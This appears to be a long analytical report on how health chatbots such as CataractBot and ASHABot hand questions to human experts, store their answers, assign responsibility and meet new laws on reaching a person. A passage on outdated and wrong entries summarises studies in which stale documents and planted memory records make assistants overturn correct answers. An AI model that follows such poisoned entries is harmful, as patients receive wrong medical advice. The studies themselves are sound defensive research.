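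Nobody has measured c for CataractBot. One of its doctors estimated that a reply took 15 to 20 seconds, which is enough to read a short answer on a familiar subject but hardly enough to open the documents it cites. Experts now approve more than 90% of the answers, up from 75% in the large study. The answers may have improved, as one doctor in the first deployment thought, or the experts may be checking less carefully. Either would raise the approval rate. The hospital could test how carefully experts check by adding a few questions from invented patients, with a known mistake in each draft answer.

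Experts can approve mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their opinion of AI in general or how reliable they thought this system was. Psychologists call this tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion automation bias, and training that only tells doctors to be sceptical may not correct it.

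*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied software that helps researchers review scientific literature. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants gave 4 or 5 out of 5 when rating how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more. Saving time is also a reason for a busy surgeon to tap "Yes".

Dang and Nguyen's study offers some hope that askers keep checking. In one half of a first-year economics course, students received podcasts, FAQs and quizzes that an AI had written from the course documents. A named teaching assistant had checked them all, and they carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified". Interviews and feedback from 36 students indicated that the label gave them a reason to use the material but did not stop them from scrutinising it.

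Marks in that half of the course rose by 2.34 out of 50 from the previous year, relative to the change in the other half. On the same comparison, the share of students below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points. The study cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the extra material, which might have helped weaker students even if nobody had checked it. The students were also preparing for an exam and could compare answers with their lecture slides, whereas a patient with a sore eye has no slides and no time to check.

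### What the final message should disclose

Patients in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) wanted to know an AI tool's accuracy, its limitations, whether a regulator had approved it and whether their clinician recommended it. A WhatsApp message has room for fewer details, and the most useful are who answered, how much the experts agreed and which words the software wrote.

Ho and Jain report that naming the doctor who verified an answer adds a lot of trust. If that doctor is a surgeon the patient will meet, the patient also knows whom to ask about the answer. ASHABot's nurses reply anonymously, so giving their role and source would have to be enough, for example "an ANM, after asking a hospital doctor".

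The number who agreed is harder to present. An ASHA needs to know whether four nurses supported a claim or one did. But Wadhwa and colleagues' second chatbot, which cited what most local ASHAs do, had more of its wrong advice accepted than the neutral one (12 of 15 pieces against 8 of 15 on the harder questions). The difference could be due to chance, but a vote count may also put social pressure on the ASHA. Including the nurses' reasons and conditions with the count, such as "if the pregnancy is normal", would be safer because the ASHA could check them against her patient's condition.

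After a surgeon corrects an answer, CataractBot shows a green tick on a new version whose wording the surgeon has never seen. The senior surgeon who reviewed the corrected answers for the knowledge base edited 49.3% of those they accepted, mostly for tone and structure. The message could say "Your surgeon corrected this answer and software wrote the wording", and include the surgeon's note. Even a note as short as "2 weeks" would let the patient spot a mistake in the longer version.

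Reis and colleagues' results suggest that mentioning the software will slightly reduce trust. But apart from any legal duty to disclose a bot, leaving it out would make the tick overstate what the doctor did. The tick is already ambiguous, because WhatsApp showed another one beside the hospital's name to confirm that the account was genuine, and a patient could easily take that one as approval of every message. Words such as "checked by your surgeon" avoid the confusion.

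### Answers that arrive late

Users often did not notice when CataractBot replaced the question mark on an answer with a tick, but they did notice a separate message that quoted the answer and said an expert had verified it. With that message, some hardly felt the wait, because they asked a question, put the phone away and read the result later.

ASHAs often overlooked ASHABot's late answers. Many also regularly cleared their WhatsApp chats because their phones ran out of storage, so an answer could arrive after its question had been deleted. A late answer should therefore repeat the question and give the date the ASHA asked it.

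A late answer should interrupt the asker if it corrects the provisional answer, but can wait if it only confirms that answer. If the correction concerns a dose, the message should also say what to do if the patient has already taken the wrong one. If the message might come too late, somebody should phone.

The software should also notify the user when it stops trying to get an answer. ASHABot's later version stops after four hours, and a short message at that point would let the ASHA stop waiting and ask someone else.

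### Who reads the question

A fallback depends on people reading questions that askers may have thought were private. ASHAs valued ASHABot as a place to ask about vaginal discharge or itching, which they would not mention to a male doctor. But one typed a question about menstruation, then deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced the bot was answering. Another avoided asking about domestic violence because she feared that someone would trace the question to her and the woman's family would suffer. Others assumed that Khushi Baby was monitoring them, as it did through other apps.

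These fears were partly justified. Ramjee and colleagues logged every message, and they and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the questions during the trial. The recordings that the bot forwarded to ANMs could also reveal who was asking. The researchers treat some of the fears as misunderstandings, and the bot did not share conversations with the ASHAs' supervisors.

Some CataractBot users, by contrast, seemed to expect staff to read their messages. One attendant signed up to reach the doctor directly, and four users sent messages meant for the staff, such as a request for a call. In 39 of the 343 messages, users addressed the bot as "Doctor", "Sir" or "Ma'am", and one patient told it what time the family would leave home for the operation. Someone who believes a doctor is reading their messages may report a serious symptom and wait for help.

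Both groups needed to know who would read a message, and when. The bot could tell them this before the first question and again whenever it offers to forward one: "I can't answer this. May I send it to several nurses, without your name?" Asking adds a tap, and some ASHAs will refuse. If an ASHA refuses to forward a question about domestic violence, the bot should give her the number of a helpline or a doctor she can call herself.

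## Saving replies for the next person who asks

Patients preparing for the same operation ask many of the same questions, so a surgeon's reply to one of them can often serve the next. Storing the reply saves the experts time and spares later patients the wait. But the assistant can also repeat a mistake, or give one surgeon's advice to another surgeon's patients, for as long as the reply stays in the knowledge base.

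### From a reply to a stored answer

Before saving a reply, the software has to remove personal details, and deleting names is not enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, studied a hospital's own AI model that sends questions about emergency patients to more capable outside models. In an ordinary version of this setup, facts such as age, sex and complaint, combined across a patient's visits, narrowed 92% of patients to ten or fewer candidates in a registry of 205,504. A village may have only one pregnant woman with epilepsy, so a stored answer should keep only the details that affect the advice.

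The next step is to check that the answer applies to other people. "When should I reach the hospital for my surgery?" has a different answer for each patient, so CataractBot's rules exclude such replies. For the rest, a senior surgeon received a spreadsheet of corrected answers at 8 pm every day, marked the ones to keep and edited their wording. At 3 am the software added them to a separate document, which the model's prompt gave priority. A correction could therefore reach other patients the next morning. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) describes a faster method, in which an AI teaching assistant adds instructors' corrections directly to its search database. This is reasonable when the instructor sets the course, but riskier in a hospital where several doctors correct the same bot.

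CataractBot's senior surgeon accepted 70.69% of the answers reviewed in the 24-week study and left 48.79% of those unchanged. Sachdeva and colleagues give 73.5% and 49.7% in the journal version. Most edits added information, and 13.33% of edits replaced specific dates, times or staff names with general terms. The stored versions were on average 84.28% longer than the operating expert's replies.

A few edits removed details. One operating expert had said that an attendant's relative could read if their existing glasses were comfortable, and otherwise could ask about temporary ones at the review visit. The senior surgeon shortened this to say that reading could resume. The shorter version is easier to follow, but it leaves out what a patient could do if their glasses no longer suited them.

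### Matching a new question to an old answer

During the study, CataractBot treated stored answers as part of the knowledge base. It wrote each reply from the three passages most relevant to the question. When a stored answer was good, the expert didn't have to correct the next reply but still had to tap once.

A later feature, which Jain calls pre-verified answers, is meant to remove the tap as well. The software starts with answers that experts have approved or corrected. It removes personal details, checks that each answer applies generally, writes other questions that the answer might settle and checks the answer against each of them. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the 20 most similar stored questions, ranks them and checks whether one of their answers is appropriate and complete. In Ho and Jain's example, one patient asks about washing their hair, and another later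 asks whether they can shampoo. The bot offers the second patient the earlier answer and asks whether it settles the question.

The final check matters because two questions can be worded almost identically but need different answers. For example, whether a patient can skip breakfast before surgery may depend on whether they have diabetes. The patient's own "yes" adds little protection because patients can tell whether an answer addresses their question, but not whether their surgeon agrees with it. Jain's diagram has no approval step for a senior surgeon, and neither source reports how often the software picks the wrong answer.

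Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested why it helps to compare questions with questions. Their system stores each corrected question with its answer and a supporting passage, and ranks the stored items by

λ × similarity(new question, stored question) + (1 − λ) × similarity(new question, supporting passage)

where λ was 0.5. "Can I shampoo?" may have little in common with a page on care after surgery but a lot in common with "When can I wash my hair?" On one set of questions, adding expert corrections hardly helped a system that compared new questions only with passages, while one that compared them only with stored questions gained 21.0 points. With the combined formula, the average score on three sets rose from 52.6 to 62.3. Retraining the model on the corrections raised it only from 52.5 to 57.3 and took longer to have any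 effect. The corrections were paraphrases of the test questions, however, and real patients' questions will match less neatly.

How a stored answer is written also matters. In tests by Bang and colleagues, the score on one question set was 36.2 before any expert corrections, 49.2 with plain answers, and 34.7 when the answer was buried in a long explanation. A surgeon who nearly doubles the length of a reply should therefore put the answer in the first sentence.

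### What improved over 24 weeks

Experts rated 65.60% of CataractBot's answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks of the study and 84.62% in the last four. "I don't know" replies fell by 7.84%, apparently in percentage points. These figures reflect the nightly updates, since Sachdeva and colleagues did not propose the pre-verified answers until the end of the study.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 1,797 questions were evenly spread, each four-week period had about 300, and a gap of 19 points is more than five times the standard error. But a before-and-after comparison without a control group can't show that the stored answers caused the rise. Patients may have asked easier questions later, and the experts may have become less strict or more used to tapping "Yes".

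The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much the stored answers could have raised the approval rate by filling gaps. Experts approved about 84% of CataractBot's proper answers but only 20% of its "I don't know" replies, so turning 7.84% of all replies from "I don't know" into proper answers would raise the approval rate by about 5 points (0.0784 × 64). The other 14 points of the increase must have come from better answers to questions the bot could already handle, or from changes in the questions or the experts.

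The hospital could separate these causes by taking a random sample of questions from the whole period and answering each one twice, once with the knowledge base from the first day and once with the version from the last. Doctors would then rate the answers without knowing which version was used. The smaller first deployment can't separate the causes either. *CataractBot* reports that approval rose by 9.9% for medical questions and 22.9% for logistical ones between the first and sixth weeks, but patients and attendants asked only 87 logistical questions in total.

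The system also saved less work than the approval rates suggest. With 300 questions in each period, about 57 fewer answers went unapproved in the last four weeks than in the first four. Over the study, the senior surgeon reviewed about 48 corrections every four weeks. The number of reviews should fall as corrections do, but early on they may offset much of the time that the other experts save.

### Replies that help only one patient

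A reply about one patient can't be reused, because the next patient who asks when to arrive needs a different time. According to the journal's counts, the senior surgeon stored about two-thirds of the corrections to medical replies but only 59 of the 124 corrections to logistical replies.

Sachdeva and colleagues inferred from message logs, without asking the experts, that this is why experts often neglected patient-specific questions. It can't explain all of the neglect, because approving a draft also seems never to have added anything to the knowledge base, yet doctors hardly ever ignored a proper draft, while coordinators ignored about one in five.

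Part of a reply to one patient can sometimes be reused for others. The senior surgeon edited and stored 28 of the 62 logistical corrections to "I don't know" replies. "Come at 7 am" is useful only to the patient who asked, but "the hospital will phone the day before to confirm your time" answers the question for every patient who has not yet had the call.

### When two surgeons disagree

CataractBot told one patient to wait 10 days after surgery before a head bath, and a surgeon approved the answer. Another surgeon later corrected the same advice to "Ideally wait for 2 weeks." The senior surgeon added the correction to the knowledge base, which still contained the 10-day figure. The bot then gave either figure, or a range between them that neither surgeon had recommended. The surgeons kept correcting it to their own preference, and each correction could become another entry.

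The approval step did not prevent this because the senior surgeon could not clearly see what the knowledge base already contained when judging each answer. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend showing the existing entries beside each new one. The senior surgeon's own preferences can also cause conflicts. For example, when an operating surgeon told an attendant to wait a month before using a sewing machine, the senior surgeon stored "around 3 weeks".

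Software cannot reliably find such conflicts by measuring how similar two entries are. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared 98 pairs of statements and found that contradictions were slightly more similar to the original (0.812 on average) than restatements (0.800). Changing "10 days" to "2 weeks" alters fewer words than rephrasing the whole sentence. Yadav's system instead records each fact's subject, relation and value, and retires the old value when a new one arrives for the same subject and relation. When forced to answer questions about changed facts, ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15–40% of the time, and Yadav's system 0–3%. Yadav's company makes the system, and the tests used simple template sentences.

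Retiring the old value works when the facts have changed, but the two surgeons disagreed at the same time. Suppose four surgeons have equal numbers of patients, and three recommend two weeks while one recommends 10 days.

| Remedy | Answers that match the patient's own surgeon |
|---|---|
| Keep both entries, and the bot gives either at random | 50% |
| Each correction replaces the previous entry | 62.5% |
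| One entry for everybody, "2 weeks" | 75% |
| A separate entry for each surgeon | 100% |

The second row shows what happens if surgeons correct every answer they disagree with. The entry then switches back and forth and is "2 weeks" three-quarters of the time.

Sachdeva and colleagues favour separate sections for each doctor. Where standard advice varies between doctors, they propose a shared sentence with a blank for the detail that differs, such as the number of days before a head bath. Each doctor fills in the blank beforehand. This should take little work, because only 7.62% of the senior surgeon's edits, or about eight answers, changed a fact, and most of those reflected personal preference.

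Separate sections, however, preserve differences that may have no medical basis. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of how doctors revise drafted answers, counts consistent core information for every patient as a benefit, since variation between clinicians can cause confusion and inequity. The hospital could therefore ask its surgeons to agree on one figure first, and use blanks only where they have a reason to differ. Without those blanks, surgeons would go back to correcting answers they disagree with.

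### Outdated and wrong entries

Stored answers also go out of date, for example when a government scheme changes its payments. *RAGStress* (2026), one of several recent tests of how such decay affects answers, simulates outdated values, mistyped numbers, contradictions and the clutter that builds up when people add documents and nobody curates them.

An outdated passage can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law or software had changed. With no instruction to trust it, an outdated passage overturned 30% of the answers that one open model had got right and 37% of another's. When the prompt told the models to follow the passage, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. CataractBot's prompt gives priority to stored answers, so its model could be especially likely to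 follow an outdated one. Newer models can also be misled. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

Jain lists three ways to handle new information that contradicts old. Two add a date, either to a separate file of experts' answers or to a correction the software attaches to the old passage. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that dates alone do little. They gave four models the same old guidance for 50 questions and changed only the date of the question. The models seldom changed their answers. When the text also gave the point at which the guidance stopped applying, one large model switched correctly in all 50 cases and another in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An entry therefore needs a line such as "replaced on 1 April by the following rule", and somebody has to write it correctly, because ranking passages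 by wrong dates can favour the outdated one.

Jain's third remedy is to have a language model rewrite the old passage so that the search can't find the outdated version. This matters because an obsolete statement can override the correction even when the model is given both (*When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, 2026). The rewriting model may change too much or miss other passages that repeat the old advice. Guo, Li and colleagues built a tool for industrial knowledge bases that infers the reason for an expert's edit, plans matching changes elsewhere and lets the user control how they are carried out (*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases*, 2026). A hospital could use the same approach and keep the old text in an archive outside the search, so it can still check what patients read in March.

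An entry that was wrong from the start is harder to notice. In a test with one mid-sized model, *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted records in an assistant's memory. Four-fifths of them were still there at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers quoted the distorted record. A citation would therefore reassure the reader even when the answer is wrong. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how wrong entries can also multiply, since an assistant may store the results it produced from them. The same could happen with pre-verified answers if a hurried surgeon approves a reply based on a bad entry and the software stores it as a second approved answer.

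If reused answers no longer go to a surgeon, the hospital loses its main chance of noticing a wrong one. It could have a surgeon check a random tenth of the reused answers. A surgeon who catches 80% of errors would then find a wrong answer after, on average, about 12 or 13 patients had received it, and one who catches 20% would find it after about 50. A surgeon should keep checking every answer about doses, because even 12 patients are too many to receive a wrong one.

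## Deciding who is responsible for the answer

A wrong entry in a knowledge base can reach patients who never dealt with the expert behind it, and even a reply to one person can have several contributors. For example, a hospital doctor gave the advice about eye donation to a nurse, and a model would then have merged it with other nurses' messages. If such an answer is wrong, somebody has to correct it, and somebody, not necessarily the same person, may have to compensate the person it harmed.

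Four parties could be responsible for an answer. The expert wrote the reply. The operator, such as a hospital or charity, chose the experts and documents and offered the service under its name. The developer built the software that transcribes and translates messages and combines replies. The asker acted on the answer. An ASHA also passes advice on to patients, so she can be answerable to them, unlike a patient using CataractBot.

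Suppose that a newborn gets an adult dose after a relayed answer.

| How the mistake arose | Who could have prevented it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The question did not mention a newborn | The ASHA, or a developer whose software could have asked | The original question |
| Speech software misheard the drug's name | The developer, or a nurse who played the recording | The recording and the transcript |
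| A nurse misremembered the dose | The nurse, or an operator that could have asked a doctor | The nurse's own message |
| The model merged the replies badly | The developer, or an operator that could have tested the merging | Every reply and the final text |
| A stored reply had gone out of date | The operator | The dated entry and the name of whoever approved it |

Without these records, people will tend to blame whoever is easiest to identify.

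### How the design moves responsibility

Naming the surgeon who answers a CataractBot question adds little to that surgeon's responsibility, because the patient is already in their care. An ANM in ASHABot's pool may be advising on a woman in another village whom she cannot examine, so naming the ANM would expose her to blame for a case she knows only from one message.

Verification makes one person responsible for the whole answer. A surgeon who taps "Yes" approves the entire draft, including sentences from documents that somebody else chose, and could hardly blame the software later. In a relay, an expert is responsible only for her own words. Pooling the replies then divides responsibility for the combined answer, sometimes to the point that nobody is responsible for it. In the contraceptive-pill example, if the one nurse's advice about missed pills were wrong, the other six could truthfully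 say that they had never mentioned it.

Rewriting an expert's reply moves part of the responsibility for it to the operator and the developer. If the bot quotes a nurse word for word, she is responsible for the wording and the operator for passing it on. If a surgeon types "2 weeks" and a model turns it into a paragraph, the surgeon can be held responsible for the figure but not for a sentence the model added. An operator that keeps both the original reply and the rewritten version can check what the model added.

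Operators can also shift responsibility to the asker through instructions. ASHABot's trainers told ASHAs that answers might be wrong and that they should consult their ANM when unsure. The warning was sensible, but an ASHA may not doubt a wrong answer that seems plausible.

### Fear of going on record

In ASHABot's trial, some ANMs did not want a record of what they didn't know. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one told Ramjee and colleagues, adding that people would judge her if the question was simple. Most ANMs therefore ignored questions they could not answer. A minority felt that the bot reduced their individual liability by combining their replies with others'.

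The nurses still had this fear even though the trainers had told them that ASHAs would not see who had replied. They may not have believed this, or they may have worried about the researchers and Khushi Baby's staff, who could see every message. Hiding a nurse's name from the asker does little to reassure her if she is afraid of her employer.

Silence also leaves the software unable to distinguish a nurse who doesn't know the answer from one who is busy, so it keeps prompting others when it might do better to ask a doctor. A "pass this on" button that left no record of who pressed it would let nurses safely admit they don't know.

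Full anonymity makes mistakes harder to correct. The ASHA who saw an ANM give albendazole too early in a pregnancy questioned her, and the ANM told her that nothing would happen. The ASHA then reported it to a doctor at a sector meeting. She could do this only because she knew who had given the drug. An ASHA who gets a bad answer from an anonymous pool has nobody to question, and the nurse who supplied it may go on giving the same advice in her own villages.

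One compromise is to hide the nurse's name from ASHAs, colleagues and supervisors, but let one doctor outside her chain of command look it up to correct a mistake. Aviation has a similar arrangement in the United States, where pilots can report their own errors to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Analysts may phone the pilot for details before removing the name from the report. A relay could likewise delete the link between nurse and reply after a few months. Until then, it would also need to keep a list of who received each answer, so that it could send them a correction.

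The operator also has to rule out other uses of the record. Ramjee and colleagues warn that the government might want to use the bot to monitor what ASHAs know and decide their incentives. Nurses who expected the same would probably reply even less. A written promise would help, although no operator can promise to withhold records from a court.

Responsibility for saved answers is easier to assign because a second person accepts it. Doctors on the research team approved additions to ASHABot's knowledge base, so an entry can carry the approving doctor's name while the nurse stays anonymous.

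### Does the "moral crumple zone" fit?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases where people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In these cases, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

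One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them.

Like those operators, an ASHABot nurse sees little, since she knows nothing about the patient and never checks the combined answer. But unlike a plant operator facing an alarm, she can ignore the question, and the ASHA does not know who she is. Ramjee and colleagues describe nurses who feared blame but none who were blamed. The concept therefore describes the nurses' fears better than what happened to them.

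A CataractBot surgeon has far more control than the operators Elish described, but her account fits the surgeon better in one respect. If the model misread a correction, the patient would naturally blame the surgeon, who never saw the final wording.

The ASHA may be the person most exposed when an answer is wrong. Two women in one village feared that the contraceptive injection Antara would make them permanently infertile. Their ASHA showed them the bot's reply that the side effects were temporary, and both came for the injection the next morning. The reply was sound, but if it had been wrong, the women would have gone to the ASHA, who had not helped write it and could not easily have checked it.

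An operator can reduce these risks by holding people responsible only for text they have seen. This requires showing the surgeon the finished version and giving the ASHA a source to cite, such as the document or the expert's role.

### When the operator has to pay

Courts have decided few cases about wrong answers from chatbots. The best known involves Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. Its reply linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused the refund.

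In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. He found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

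Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. He had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. Air Canada had to pay him C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The same reasoning would probably make an operator liable for a relayed reply, because the asker receives it in the same chat and under the same name as automatic replies. A hospital that blamed an anonymous nurse for a wrong reply would be making much the same argument as Air Canada. The label "Checked by your surgeon" makes it more reasonable to rely on an answer, and "not yet checked" makes it less reasonable, though a warning may not excuse an operator that knew its answers were often wrong.

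The decision does not bind other courts, including those in India, and it concerned a refund. A patient who sues over an injury usually has to prove that the care fell below an accepted standard and caused the harm, which is much harder than documenting a purchase.

Whether the operator can then recover the money from the developer depends on their contract. Utah has an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum* by Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford. She finds the agreement unclear about how far Doctronic is accountable if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start.

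Together these problems could leave a gap in responsibility. In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews every recommendation, so there is someone to question about each renewal. Once the review stops, there is no such person, and only the contract and general law determine who pays. The state's Medical Licensing Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. A relay goes through a similar change when it starts reusing stored answers without an expert's check, and its operator should decide who is responsible before that happens.

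### Laws on reaching a person

Lawmakers have mostly regulated a different problem, customers who can't get past a chatbot. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on this problem, starts from the observation that such chatbots are everywhere and "everybody hates them". A union of communications workers sponsored the bill, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

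GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the signed text of a law covering businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give an appointment time within one business day. After connecting the customer, it must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. "Commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve this count as good faith, so missing the 15-minute target does not by itself break the law.

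Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The National Law Review points out that customers might still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them base a claim on the breach of another statute.

The law requires a live handoff in which an agent connects with the customer, and passing messages through software would probably not count. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, appointments or billing, so a Californian version of CataractBot would fall outside the law. Pharmacies bound by the state's rules on consulting patients can comply by returning a call within one business hour.

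New York City's proposal, published on 20 October 2026, comes closer to addressing relays. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that Samuel Levine, the city's consumer commissioner, accused companies of hiding behind technology to ignore complaints and block refunds. The proposal would require automated systems to identify themselves and let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button. According to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida* (2026), when nobody is free or the wait is unreasonably long, a business may offer alternatives such as an email address, a form, or a message with a stated time for the reply.

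The last option resembles a relay if a person actually answers. The rule would also bar a business from advertising customer service while repeatedly giving "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information", according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). A relay that repeatedly sent customers wrong answers might therefore break the rule even if experts had written them.

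National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that under the city's proposed rules, a business could not escape responsibility by blaming technology for unlawful conduct, which is also the Canadian tribunal's view. The business would have to keep records for three years. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* adds that the records would have to show, for each conversation, whether the customer was offered a transfer, whether they used it and what happened next. Fines would range from $525 to $3,500. The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

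The European Union has a right of this kind for financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as online loans. Under Directive 2023/2673, if the provider uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing, and in justified cases afterwards. The person who responds must use the same language as the information about the contract. National laws have had to apply these rules since 19 June 2026. The directive sets no limit on how long the consumer can be made to wait. A written reply from an identifiable employee might satisfy it, but the aim is to help people understand a contract, which is easier in conversation.

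### Laws on automated decisions

Other rules concern decisions rather than answers. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the regulation allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 might apply to a chatbot that refuses someone free treatment, but not to one that explains yoga after surgery, because it makes no decision about the person.

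The GDPR matters to fallbacks mainly for its idea of what a human has to contribute to a decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. An expert who approved a refusal after reading two lines would probably not meet that standard.

A similar right takes effect in Colorado on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, people can ask for meaningful human review of an adverse automated decision as far as is commercially reasonable. A company that refuses has to justify the refusal with specific evidence. For now, a federal court order restricts enforcement.

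Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include emergency triage but not general health questions, although a health chatbot could still count as high-risk if the law treats it as a medical device that needs outside certification.

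Article 14 would be relevant to a verifying surgeon, who supervises what the system sends out, but hardly relevant to an ASHABot nurse, who sees single questions and cannot stop anything.

| Law | Date | Live handoff | Relayed expert replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, for large businesses | Probably not enough to comply |
| New York City proposal | Not yet adopted | Yes | Possibly, if a person answers by a stated time |
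| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Since 19 June 2026 | Yes, for financial services | Unclear |
| GDPR Article 22 | Since 25 May 2018 | No, but people can contest a decision | Only if the answer amounts to a decision |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | From 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted | No, but people can request a review | Only if the answer amounts to a decision |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Mainly verification, in high-risk systems |

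None of them makes an expert in a relay responsible for a wrong reply, or protects her from blame. That depends on ordinary negligence law, the rules of her profession and what her employer has promised.

### The case against a fixed waiting time

In April 2026, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, and ten other business groups wrote to California legislators to oppose the bill's time limits. At the time, the bill barred any hold longer than five minutes and more than ten minutes of holds in total. The groups argued that agents would rush callers to reach the next one and make more mistakes. Their best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer and wants to move a pension. The agent has to verify the death, the caller's identity and the legal authority, and rushing these checks makes fraud more likely. New employees and callers who speak another language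 also need more time.

The letter also objects to the cost. It interprets the bill as requiring every covered business to staff a telephone line from 8 am to 6 pm every day, and estimates that some would need hundreds more workers. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) likewise calls the bill's limits too rigid.

Legislators accepted many of these points. The signed law has longer limits, the good-faith standard and the option of an appointment. It follows the business's own hours and doesn't require companies without a phone line to set one up, as long as customers can promptly reach a person another way.

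The remaining difficulty is that waiting times depend on team size and swings in demand, which the letter also mentions. Extending the earlier queueing model to several agents, each handling an average of six calls an hour, shows how much.

| Agents | Calls per hour | Share of callers who wait over 5 minutes | Share who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 77% | 65% |
| 10 | 50 | 21% | 4% |
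| 10 | 58 | 75% | 53% |

A team of ten does far better than one person with the same load per head, because a caller can go to whichever agent finishes first. This supports the decision to cover only very large companies. A clinic with one nurse could not meet a 15-minute limit without paying her to sit idle much of the day. The last row assumes that a 16% rise in calls lasts long enough for the queue to settle. The rise increases the share of callers who wait longer than the limit from very few to most, which justifies the appointment option.

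Reaching a human agent quickly also does little good if the agent cannot help. According to the National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that human agents will solve customers' problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asks how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem.

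California avoids Fulop's question by leaving the choice to the customer, who can ask for a person however good the chatbot's answer was. ASHAs did not have this choice in the ASHABot trial. A button under each answer would let an ASHA who doubted it ask for an expert. The nurses would get more questions, but some would concern confidently stated mistakes that the software had not detected.

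## Measuring whether the fallback works

An operator can tell whether its fallback works only by tracking questions from when people ask them to what people do with the replies. Questions drop out at every stage, so a figure for one stage can look good because the failures happened at another.

### From the question to what the asker does

The share of questions that the assistant defers is easy to count, and a low share looks like success because it spares the experts. It is good news only if the answers the assistant keeps to itself are right. Let d be the share of questions deferred, a the share of the assistant's own answers that are right, and g the share of deferred questions that end in a right answer while the asker can still use it. The share of askers who get a right answer in time is then

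(1 − d) × a + d × g

The table compares three invented services.

| Service | Deferred (d) | Own answers right (a) | Deferred questions answered well (g) | Askers who get a right answer | Askers who get a wrong answer from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 80% | 89.5% | 9.5% |
| B | 20% | 98% | 80% | 94.4% | 1.6% |
| C | 20% | 98% | 7% | 79.8% | 1.6% |

Service A defers least often and misinforms about six times as many people as the other two. B and C defer equally often, but few people whose questions go to C's experts get a useful answer, much as in ASHABot's trial.

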